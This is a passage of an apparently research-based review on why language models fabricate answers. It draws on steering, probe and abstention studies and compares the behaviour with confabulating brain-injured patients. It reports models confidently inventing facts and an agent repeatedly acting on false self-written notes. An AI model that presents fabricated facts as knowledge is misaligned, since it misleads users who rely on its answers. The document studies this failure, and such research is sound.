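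Not all models decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked several small models 784 questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about these later events. It confidently gave wrong answers to many questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. A search through 32,768 autoencoder features found several associated with declining but none that generally marked fabrications. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and declines only in response to particular cues.

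Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5 percent of the questions it didn't get right about later events, while Qwen declined about a third. Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and that the published account of Qwen's training describes nothing similar.

These differences support the incentive account's broad claim that training determines how readily a model answers. They contradict the simpler idea that post-training always makes models answer more readily. But Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways, so comparing them is much weaker evidence than the experiment by Wei and colleagues, who changed only the reward.

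The Karpathy error is also hard to explain by rewarded guessing alone, because Haiku declined a similar question about a less familiar name. Training could still be responsible in another way. If the examples that taught Haiku to decline mostly involved obscure names, it could have learned to decline when a name was unfamiliar rather than when it didn't know the answer.

Some of the readiness to answer may develop before any training with rewards. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons associated with hallucination and amplified them, which made the models accept more false premises, follow more harmful instructions and agree with users more. The same neurons also helped predict hallucinations in the corresponding base models, so the paper concludes that they arise in pretraining. It interprets them as reflecting a general tendency to comply, which would make fabricating an answer a form of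 compliance.

### Invented names that a model detects but answers about

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (June 2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues compared how well a model detects invented names with how often it declines to answer questions about them. They asked the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" along with matching questions about real things. A probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth of the model's 26 layers onwards. Yet the model fabricated answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

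The team asked whether the direction that detects invented names is also the one that produces refusals. To build the detection direction, they took the model's output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted those for confident ones such as "Paris". They built the refusal direction in the same way from words such as "cannot" and "Yes". The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an angle of about 83 degrees between them (a cosine of 0.12).

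The team built a second detection direction from average activations. It separated real from invented names perfectly, but adding it made the model decline less often. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06.

Overlap between the word lists makes the cosine of 0.12 less informative. In both directions, "I" counts positively and "The" negatively, while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the weight vectors for all these words were equally long and perpendicular to one another, the overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The overlap may also help explain why four models from three families gave similar values, between 0.12 and 0.20.

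The cosine between the two directions was almost the same before and after instruction tuning, at 0.1197 and 0.1200. Galeone and colleagues conclude from this that pretraining creates the gap. But they built both directions from the output weights, so the similar values show only that tuning barely changed the relation between those weights. Tuning did change the activations. In the base model, real names scored as more uncertain than invented ones on the detection direction, and tuning reversed the order.

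Galeone and colleagues warn against using the cosine to predict whether steering will work. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and still declined every question about an invented name.

The team then tried to repair the gap by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. The new direction consists of 0.97 parts detection and 0.26 parts refusal (the cosine and sine of 15 degrees). They added it at a fixed strength on 115 new questions:

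| Questions | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40% declined | 73% declined |
| Plausible invented facts, such as a "Treaty of Valmora" (30) | 13% declined | 60% declined |
| Easy real facts (25) | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts (20) | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented (10) | 60% correct | 60% correct |

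The angle may have contributed little to this result. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the model declined 60 percent of the time without steering and 80 to 90 percent with steering, at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees. The larger test did not compare the rotated direction with the original directions.

The repair added the same push to every question, so the push carried no information about which names were invented. Yet the model declined many more questions about invented things while keeping almost all its correct answers about real ones. Some difference between real and invented things must therefore already affect the model's decision whether to answer. That difference may only be that a well-remembered capital has a bigger lead over the alternatives than a guess does. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the push worked like a higher response criterion. This suggests that the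 link between detection and refusal was weak or the criterion was low, but not that the link was missing.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) show that the success of steering depends on how researchers build the direction. They built one from pairs of questions that differed only in the name, such as who wrote "Pride and Prejudice" and who wrote "Starlight Reverie", a novel that doesn't exist. Adding this direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model decline to answer more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Directions built from separately collected sets of questions had consistently smaller effects. Steering may therefore fail because the direction was poorly chosen, even if the model does use the signal.

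The team also built directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and each direction affected refusals of the other kinds. Pushing a model along a direction for missing knowledge may therefore act partly by making the model more likely to decline in general.

Galeone and colleagues also tested easy cases, since a name like Norlandia sounds invented. Their models had only 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest was hard to steer despite having a similar cosine. Their probe separated common from obscure real things almost as well, at 0.993, so odd spelling can't be the whole explanation. But recognizing a name is different from knowing the right fact, and probes are much worse at detecting wrong answers.

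### Four attempts to correct clinical errors

*Interpretability without actionability*, the March 2026 study in which Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 45.1 percent of hazardous medical cases despite a probe AUROC of 0.982, also tested whether steering could correct such errors. It tried four corrections, one on a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through thousands of labelled medical concepts. The table gives the best result for each on the main test:

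| Correction | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Fixing autoencoder features at their average for detected hazards (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding the difference between detected and missed hazards at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding the same kind of difference at layer 23, with a stronger push (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

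Setting randomly chosen concepts in Steerling-8B to zero corrected 26 missed hazards but made the model miss 29 it had previously detected, so targeting hazard-related concepts brought no advantage. The autoencoder identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but altering the top 20 had no effect. Altering random features also had no effect, so the alterations may have been too weak for the test to be informative. Only the last two methods did more good than harm, and even the better one left 76 percent of the missed hazards uncorrected.

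The paper concludes that steering can't reliably turn a model's knowledge into action, but the gap between the two may have been smaller than it seems. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would therefore separate hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

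Second, the scoring software looked for keywords and often missed advice in the third person, such as telling someone to contact the patient's doctor. A better version raised the measured detection rate from 45.1 to 72.9 percent, so the model had flagged about 40 of the 79 hazards that the study counted as missed. The steering direction came from the difference between detected and missed hazards, so it probably also captured some differences in wording.

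The study is therefore weak evidence about a gap between knowledge and action, and it tests failure to flag a hazard, which is a different error from inventing a fact. But it shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee that researchers can use the same information to correct a model.

### Evidence from larger models

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B while it answered multiple-choice factual questions with an option to abstain. The model is more than ten times the size of the Gemma model in the Galeone study. They built the steering direction from 25 questions on which the model was confident and 25 on which it was not. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

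Pushing the model's activations towards high confidence made it abstain less, and pushing them towards low confidence made it abstain more. The pushes were at most 6 percent of the activations' normal size, compared with about 200 percent in the study by Ferrando and colleagues. They worked mainly by shifting confidence between answering and abstaining, and less by changing how the model turned confidence into a decision.

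This is strong evidence against the idea that the confidence signal has no effect, at least in multiple-choice tests. But the team ranked questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining, so the direction probably contains some of the tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence, without telling them that a second task would follow. The models then decided whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning step by step, stated confidence generally predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

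In Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, activations just after the answer indicated whether the model would later stand by it. The direction in activation space for this decision was roughly perpendicular to the one for correctness. In Gemma 4, steering activations along a direction for stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

So larger models also show a gap between information about correctness and the decision to answer, on questions about real things. The gap is partial, because every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by about 3 to 22 percentage points depending on the model and test. Kumaran describes the signal behind the decision as readiness to commit. This is close to the false-signal version of the monitoring account, since the models act on a signal only loosely related to being right.

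### A low criterion or a weak link

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters decide whether to answer or admit ignorance. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The team took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an admission of ignorance. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of the difference matched what the model did in 97.6 percent of cases.

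Some of the questions were unanswerable, such as questions about a text that doesn't contain the answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. Information about whether a question is answerable therefore reaches the last step, but the models still answered many of the unanswerable questions.

The team traced the margin to a small set of components, typically about 5 percent of the model. Components that favour answering act mostly in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold reduced unwarranted answers from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but unwarranted abstentions rose from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect on both rates. Removing the abstaining components made the models answer more but reduced the AUROC by only 0.03.

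Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a correction that comes too late and is too weak to reverse an earlier commitment. It also looks very much like a change in response criterion, because one kind of error falls as the other rises, while discrimination stays about the same.

A low criterion explains only part of the problem. The team trained a small classifier that takes the same components as separate inputs and decides when to abstain. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' decisions, and it cut unwarranted abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. Its AUROC was also about 0.08 higher than the margin's. Changing the criterion can't raise the AUROC, so the models must lose some useful information when they combine the components into a single decision. The classifier also improved decisions in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. These results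 don't cover wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as Kalai's birthday.

Steering that seems to restore the link may also mostly change how a response begins. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations towards declining on 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. With a push slightly smaller than the activations' normal size, 97 percent of responses began with typical refusal wording such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30 percent ended as refusals. The rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, produced about the same share of refusals.

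Pushing the opposite way on 30 questions the model had declined turned most of its refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals had not been blocking correct ones. This direction therefore controls how a response begins, and what follows depends largely on whether the model has the fact.

Whether models fail to detect ignorance or fail to act on it therefore depends on the question. Models detect invented names very well, but their later decision favours answering anyway. When the name is familiar but the fact is missing, as in the Karpathy case, the signal is wrong, and a model that acted on it perfectly would still fabricate. These fabrications are harder to prevent, because strengthening the link between the signal and the decision to answer would make the model follow the false signal more closely.

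None of these experiments can show why the link between the signal and abstention is weak, because they all altered models that had already been trained. Researchers could find out by training one copy of a model with a binary reward and another with a ternary reward, as Wei and colleagues did, and then steering both copies along the same direction. If the binary reward had weakened the link, the same change in the signal would affect abstention less in that copy. If it had only lowered the criterion for answering, a constant push towards abstaining should make that copy decline nearly the same questions as the other.

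## Behavioural tests of models, including tests taken from the clinic

Researchers can also test the link between confidence and answering without access to a model's activations. They vary only the penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt and count how often the model abstains. Abstention should rise with the penalty if models weigh payoffs, and hardly change if they answer out of habit or if their confidence doesn't affect the decision to answer.

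### Penalties stated in the prompt

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 multiple-choice questions and a scoring rule. Under the harshest rule, a correct answer and a refusal both scored zero and an error lost a point, so a model could gain nothing by answering. The models still refused only 6 to 42 percent of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

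The team then removed the question and had the models either pick one of four boxes under the same rule or decline to pick. The models declined 93 to 99 percent of the time. So they could work out what the rule implied, but they mostly failed to apply it when they also had to answer a question and estimate how likely their answer was to be right.

Splitting the task into three prompts, asking first for an answer, then for a confidence, and then for a decision, helped. With one point for a correct answer and a penalty of 8 for an error, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05 per question. It would score about −3.21 if it answered every question and got 53 percent right, and zero if it never answered. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt rarely helped.

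With a penalty of 4, the separate prompts raised GPT-4o's score only from −1.41 to −1.12. Answering calls for 80 percent confidence at a penalty of 4 and 89 percent at a penalty of 8. GPT-4o therefore probably stated a confidence between these two levels for many questions, although it got only about half of them right. The separate prompts tied its decision to answer to its stated confidence, but that confidence was far too high.

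Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten mostly newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. Yet the penalty barely changed how often the models abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions that they mostly answered wrongly. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

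Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but don't act on it. This describes some of the ten models better than others. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51 percent. Answering was justified only at a confidence of at least 91 percent, but just 19 percent of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence, which is a failure of control. Qwen3-Next-Think stated an average confidence of over 93 percent, so answering at a penalty of 10 was often consistent with its own estimate. But its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 82 points, which is a failure of monitoring.

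The team also applied the rule for the models, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty. All ten models then scored higher, but still below zero, the score for never answering. The improvement shows that the models should have abstained more, but not that their stated confidence could be used to identify the answers worth giving.

### When models do respond to the stakes

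In other studies, models responded more clearly to the stated threshold. The four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as it rose, though not nearly enough. Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, using multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions. They told GPT-4o to estimate its chance of being right without writing the estimate down, then either answer or choose a fifth option, to ask an oracle for advice.

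As the threshold rose, GPT-4o abstained more and its remaining answers became more accurate. The team had measured the model's confidence in each answer before offering the option to abstain. That confidence predicted abstention about as strongly as the stated threshold did, which is hard to explain if confidence has no connection to the decision to abstain. GPT-4o was too cautious. When its measured confidence was 80 percent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46 percent.

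The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of it. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80 percent of the time at a threshold of 100 percent, and the researchers used the most effective one. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions in an earlier test that encouraged caution. So the study shows that the link can work, but not how common a working link is.

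The disagreement may arise partly because Kumaran's team stated the threshold, while Wang's team stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. But Kalai's team mostly described the scoring as partial credit for abstaining, and a small extra test with penalties gave similar results. The studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

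A paraphrase shouldn't matter this much if models simply weighed payoffs. A fixed habit of answering doesn't fit either, because a short instruction can sometimes suspend it. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same in *UtilityBench* with 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline. Without extra instruction, four current models each answered more than 70 percent of them. A short hint about refusing made all four decline more often.

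Telling models to consider the risks before answering had mixed effects. Lei and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 1, weighting each error by the seriousness of its consequences. The hint that they could refuse raised Qwen3.7 Plus from 0.66 to 0.77, but the risk instruction raised it only to 0.67. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the risk instruction did slightly better than the hint. Models seem to respond more reliably when told they may refuse than when given a reason to.

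Models may also miss risks that nobody points out. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks, to see whether they could both act when they should and hold back when they shouldn't. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5 percent of pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. The models were no better at holding back when an action would change something than when they only had to provide information.

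### Letting stated confidence control the work

A model's confidence can also be used to decide how much effort to spend on a problem. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* reports that nine models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but didn't consistently reason for longer when they were less sure. In the paper, a program outside the model asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence before it started on a problem and again after each attempt. The program then used a simple classifier, fitted on 100 separate problems, to decide whether to accept the answer or try again.

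Accuracy on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning rose from 48.3 to 56.9 percent. Much of this gain came from making more attempts, since a method that made four attempts at every problem and combined them without using confidence reached 53.7 percent. The confidence reports therefore added about three points and cut the cost per question from $1.42 to $0.78.

This is good evidence that the model had a useful signal that it didn't use without being prompted, as in the unused-signal version of the monitoring account. Stated confidence helped identify problems that needed more work, but it did not reliably identify the best of several attempts at one problem, so the program hid it when making the final choice. The program also never abstained, so its success doesn't show that the same signal would prevent fabrication.

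### Longer reasoning and fewer refusals

If models fabricate because they don't check their answers, letting them reason for longer should help. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable or underspecified questions from 20 datasets, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page. Yona and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer reasoning makes models worse at abstaining.

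Lei and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from AbstentionBench and tested four models with reasoning on and off. Both conditions included the hint about refusing. The first and last columns of figures are calculated from their published rates. The last column shows d′, which measures how well a model's decision to answer separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Model and reasoning | Answerable, attempted | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, declined | d′ |
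|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, off | 88% | 61% | 79% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 96% | 77% | 63% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off | 84% | 58% | 86% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, on | 96% | 76% | 68% | 2.2 |
| MiMo V2.5, off | 82% | 60% | 82% | 1.8 |
| MiMo V2.5, on | 95% | 74% | 58% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus, off | 92% | 68% | 85% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus, on | 92% | 75% | 76% | 2.1 |

Reasoning hardly changed d′ in the first three models. They attempted more questions of every kind, as they would with a lower response criterion. With reasoning, Qwen attempted the same share of answerable questions as before but declined fewer unanswerable ones, so its discrimination got worse.

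Some of this readiness is justified, because the models also solved more of the answerable questions. But the gains and losses nearly cancel out, and GPT-5.6 Luna handled about 70 percent of all questions properly in either mode.

Yona and colleagues suggest that current training rewards models for ending a line of reasoning with an answer. This fits the incentive account, but the comparison can't confirm it because it only turns reasoning mode on and off in a model that is already trained. A model that reasons for longer may also find an interpretation of an unclear question that has an answer. For some of these questions, the right response is to ask what the user meant, so not every answer is a fabrication.

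The result does resemble one from the clinic, where executive tests did not distinguish confabulating patients from equally amnesic ones.

### Error rates of current models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that scores a wrong guess below an abstention. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder version launched in October, reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right.

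The last figure is easy to misread. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22 percent of the questions wrong. Those errors make up about 69 percent of the questions it didn't get right, but only 24 percent of the answers it gave. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. The full results follow from these numbers, apart from small rounding errors:

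| Model | Correct | Wrong | Withheld or partial | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

Fable made over four times as many errors as Carbon, even though it gave more correct answers and so had fewer questions left to get wrong. Abstention explains more of the difference than knowledge does, since Carbon withheld far more answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but wasn't among the top three by net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48 percent of the questions correctly.

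Abstention alone can't explain Carbon's result. If Carbon had withheld answers at random, it would have got about 93 percent right by answering every question, far above the best accuracy that Artificial Analysis reports. So it must have withheld mostly wrong answers. If a quarter of the withheld answers were right, Carbon would have got 68 percent right by answering every question, the same as Fable, and its AUROC would be about 0.94. If half were right, its AUROC would be about 0.86.

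These estimates assume that confidence follows two normal distributions, and they depend on answers that Carbon never gave. But both are above the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in published results. Yona and colleagues also noted that no model gave many correct answers with few errors on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 prompts listed in Google DeepMind's *Evals*. Carbon seems to have come closer to doing so, though on different questions.

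Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models 3,000 questions that they should have little or no chance of answering correctly. The questions asked about invented things, events after the model's training, extremely obscure facts, or details missing from a supplied document. Overall honesty scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. All the models were nearly perfect at finding facts that a document did contain, so basic reading ability can't explain the range.

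Two of the three parts of this score measure how often a model holds back or avoids a false assertion. A model that declined every question would get full marks on both, so a high score may reflect a high criterion for answering rather than good monitoring. The third part measures how well stated confidence matched accuracy in the answers a model gave, and models that held back more did not reliably score higher on it. This is consistent with monitoring and control being separate abilities, but 14 models are too few to establish that.

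### Clinical categories applied to model errors

*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters for three features from Kopelman's 1987 study. It measures confident delivery by the model's uncertainty about each token, elaboration by the amount of added detail, and failed self-monitoring by the gap between stated and actual confidence. The test covers 200 of the model's responses to trivia questions.

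With reasoning on, the model attempted every question, fabricated answers to 66 percent and got 17 percent right. With reasoning off, it refused 69 percent and got 3 percent right. A lower threshold for answering could explain most of this difference, which the paper describes as a change of character from refuser to confabulator. Of the questions it didn't refuse, the model got about 10 percent right with reasoning off and 17 percent with it on, so its answers didn't become less reliable when it started answering everything.

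The paper's labels also differ from Kopelman's. It classes 29 percent of the responses as spontaneous confabulations (confident and elaborate) and 37 percent as provoked (briefer). By Kopelman's definition all of these would be provoked, because they were responses to trivia questions. The automatic labels agreed well with 50 labels assigned by hand, which shows that the categories are consistent but not that they match what happens in patients.

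A more useful distinction is between errors a model makes because it lacks a fact and errors it makes despite having the fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, test for this by rephrasing a question in 30 ways without adding hints, and by varying the instructions and the randomness of the output. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the question about Moses and the ark. If none does, they call the error a confabulation, unless the model sometimes says it is unsure, in which case they don't count the error as a hallucination.

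Kim and colleagues used these categories to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The reduction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, as one would expect if confabulations reflect missing knowledge. The detection methods mostly flagged responses in which the model had already expressed uncertainty. For confabulations, signals from inside the model were more informative than signals from its output.

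However, an error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one rephrasing of the question correctly, and models answered only 13 to 17 percent of rephrasings correctly for the typical illusion. Some of these right answers may be lucky guesses. A model with a 5 percent chance of guessing correctly has a 79 percent chance of being right at least once in 30 independent tries. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a fact as known only if the model gave it six times out of six.

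The patient studies also suggest that what Kim's team calls a semantic illusion may be closer to clinical confabulation than what the team calls confabulation. In Kan's experiment, the confabulating patients were the most easily misled by questions like the one about Moses. C's false answers, such as the one about his job as an aircraft technician, came from real memories.

### Agents that keep acting on false memories

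Some agents write down what went wrong after each failed attempt and read these notes before trying again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs of one such agent, based on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, doing household tasks in a text simulation. In 16 of the 50 tasks that produced any notes, the agent kept writing nearly the same note. None of the 121 notes for those 16 tasks mentioned the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

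The simulation restated the correct task before every attempt, so the agent was relying on a false record despite repeated evidence against it. Schnider's retired psychiatrist behaved similarly, but the cause could be quite different, because the agent's false beliefs were written in its prompt and it had no instruction to prefer the task description over them.

Deleting the notes let the agent solve two of the 16 tasks on its first attempt. With the notes, those two had taken seven and eight attempts. The agent still failed the other 14 after ten attempts without notes, so it is clear in only two cases that the false memories caused the trouble. The paper is also inconsistent about the original runs. It reports that the 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, but a later table lists none of them as solved.

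Dixit and colleagues then had a program list the failed actions, so the agent no longer had to diagnose its own mistakes. With this list, 86 percent of its notes mentioned the right object, but it still solved only three tasks. The result is a little like that of the treatment trial in Granada, where specific feedback corrected the false record as well. But the patients also gave many more correct answers, whereas the agent mostly still could not do the task.

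### How well the comparison with patients holds up

Confabulating patients lost a working check on their memories, but nobody has shown that most fabricating models have lost anything. The closest thing to a lesion study is the experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, who removed a direction for unknown names from Gemma 2 and made it refuse far less often. Together with the patient studies, this supports the idea that a system can keep its knowledge and fluency while failing to reject false answers. But an ordinary fabricating model may have no damaged part to repair, because it may never have learned to check its answers, and adults with brain injuries are a poor guide to that case.

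Patients and models also differ in how they handle questions that have no answer. When asked about things that don't exist, the patients in Nahum and colleagues' study nearly always admitted ignorance, while the small Gemma model tested by Galeone and colleagues usually made up an answer. Newer models do better, but the 20 models tested by Lei and colleagues declined between 59 and 92 percent of the questions they should have, even with a hint about refusing. A model that answers nearly everything is unlike the typical confabulating patient, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

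Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better match for the patients. It declined to answer about a little-known researcher but answered about a famous one, much as most patients admit ignorance until a familiar but wrong memory comes to mind. The patient studies are therefore most useful for understanding the errors that remain once a model has learned to decline the easy cases, where a false signal of knowing is a serious possibility. The studies are much less useful for explaining why a model invents a birthday for someone who barely appears in its training data.

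Patients and models also differ in what might push them to answer. Developers train models with rewards, which can make guessing more common without the model having any motive. No experiment has shown that a model feels embarrassed when it doesn't know something, but the incentive account doesn't require embarrassment, so the weak evidence for it in patients doesn't count against that account. The patient studies also can't show that models fabricate only because of poor monitoring, since nobody trained the patients to guess.

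Advice to prefer silence may not transfer well to models either. Patients in Granada received it along with practice and feedback, and they improved without staying silent more often. When Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3.7 Plus the hint about refusing, it declined more questions, but the share of answerable questions it got right fell from 73 to 68 percent. A higher criterion for answering would produce both changes, so the hint alone probably didn't improve the model's monitoring.

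A direct comparison would need to give people and models the same test. Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, propose one that uses ambiguous or misleading cues to provoke false memories, but they have not yet reported results. Kan's experiment would be a good basis for such a test. A language model that accepted "Moses" but rejected an unrelated name would have a weak check, like the patients who did not confabulate. A model that accepted both names, even though it could name Noah when asked directly, would be much more like the patients who confabulated.
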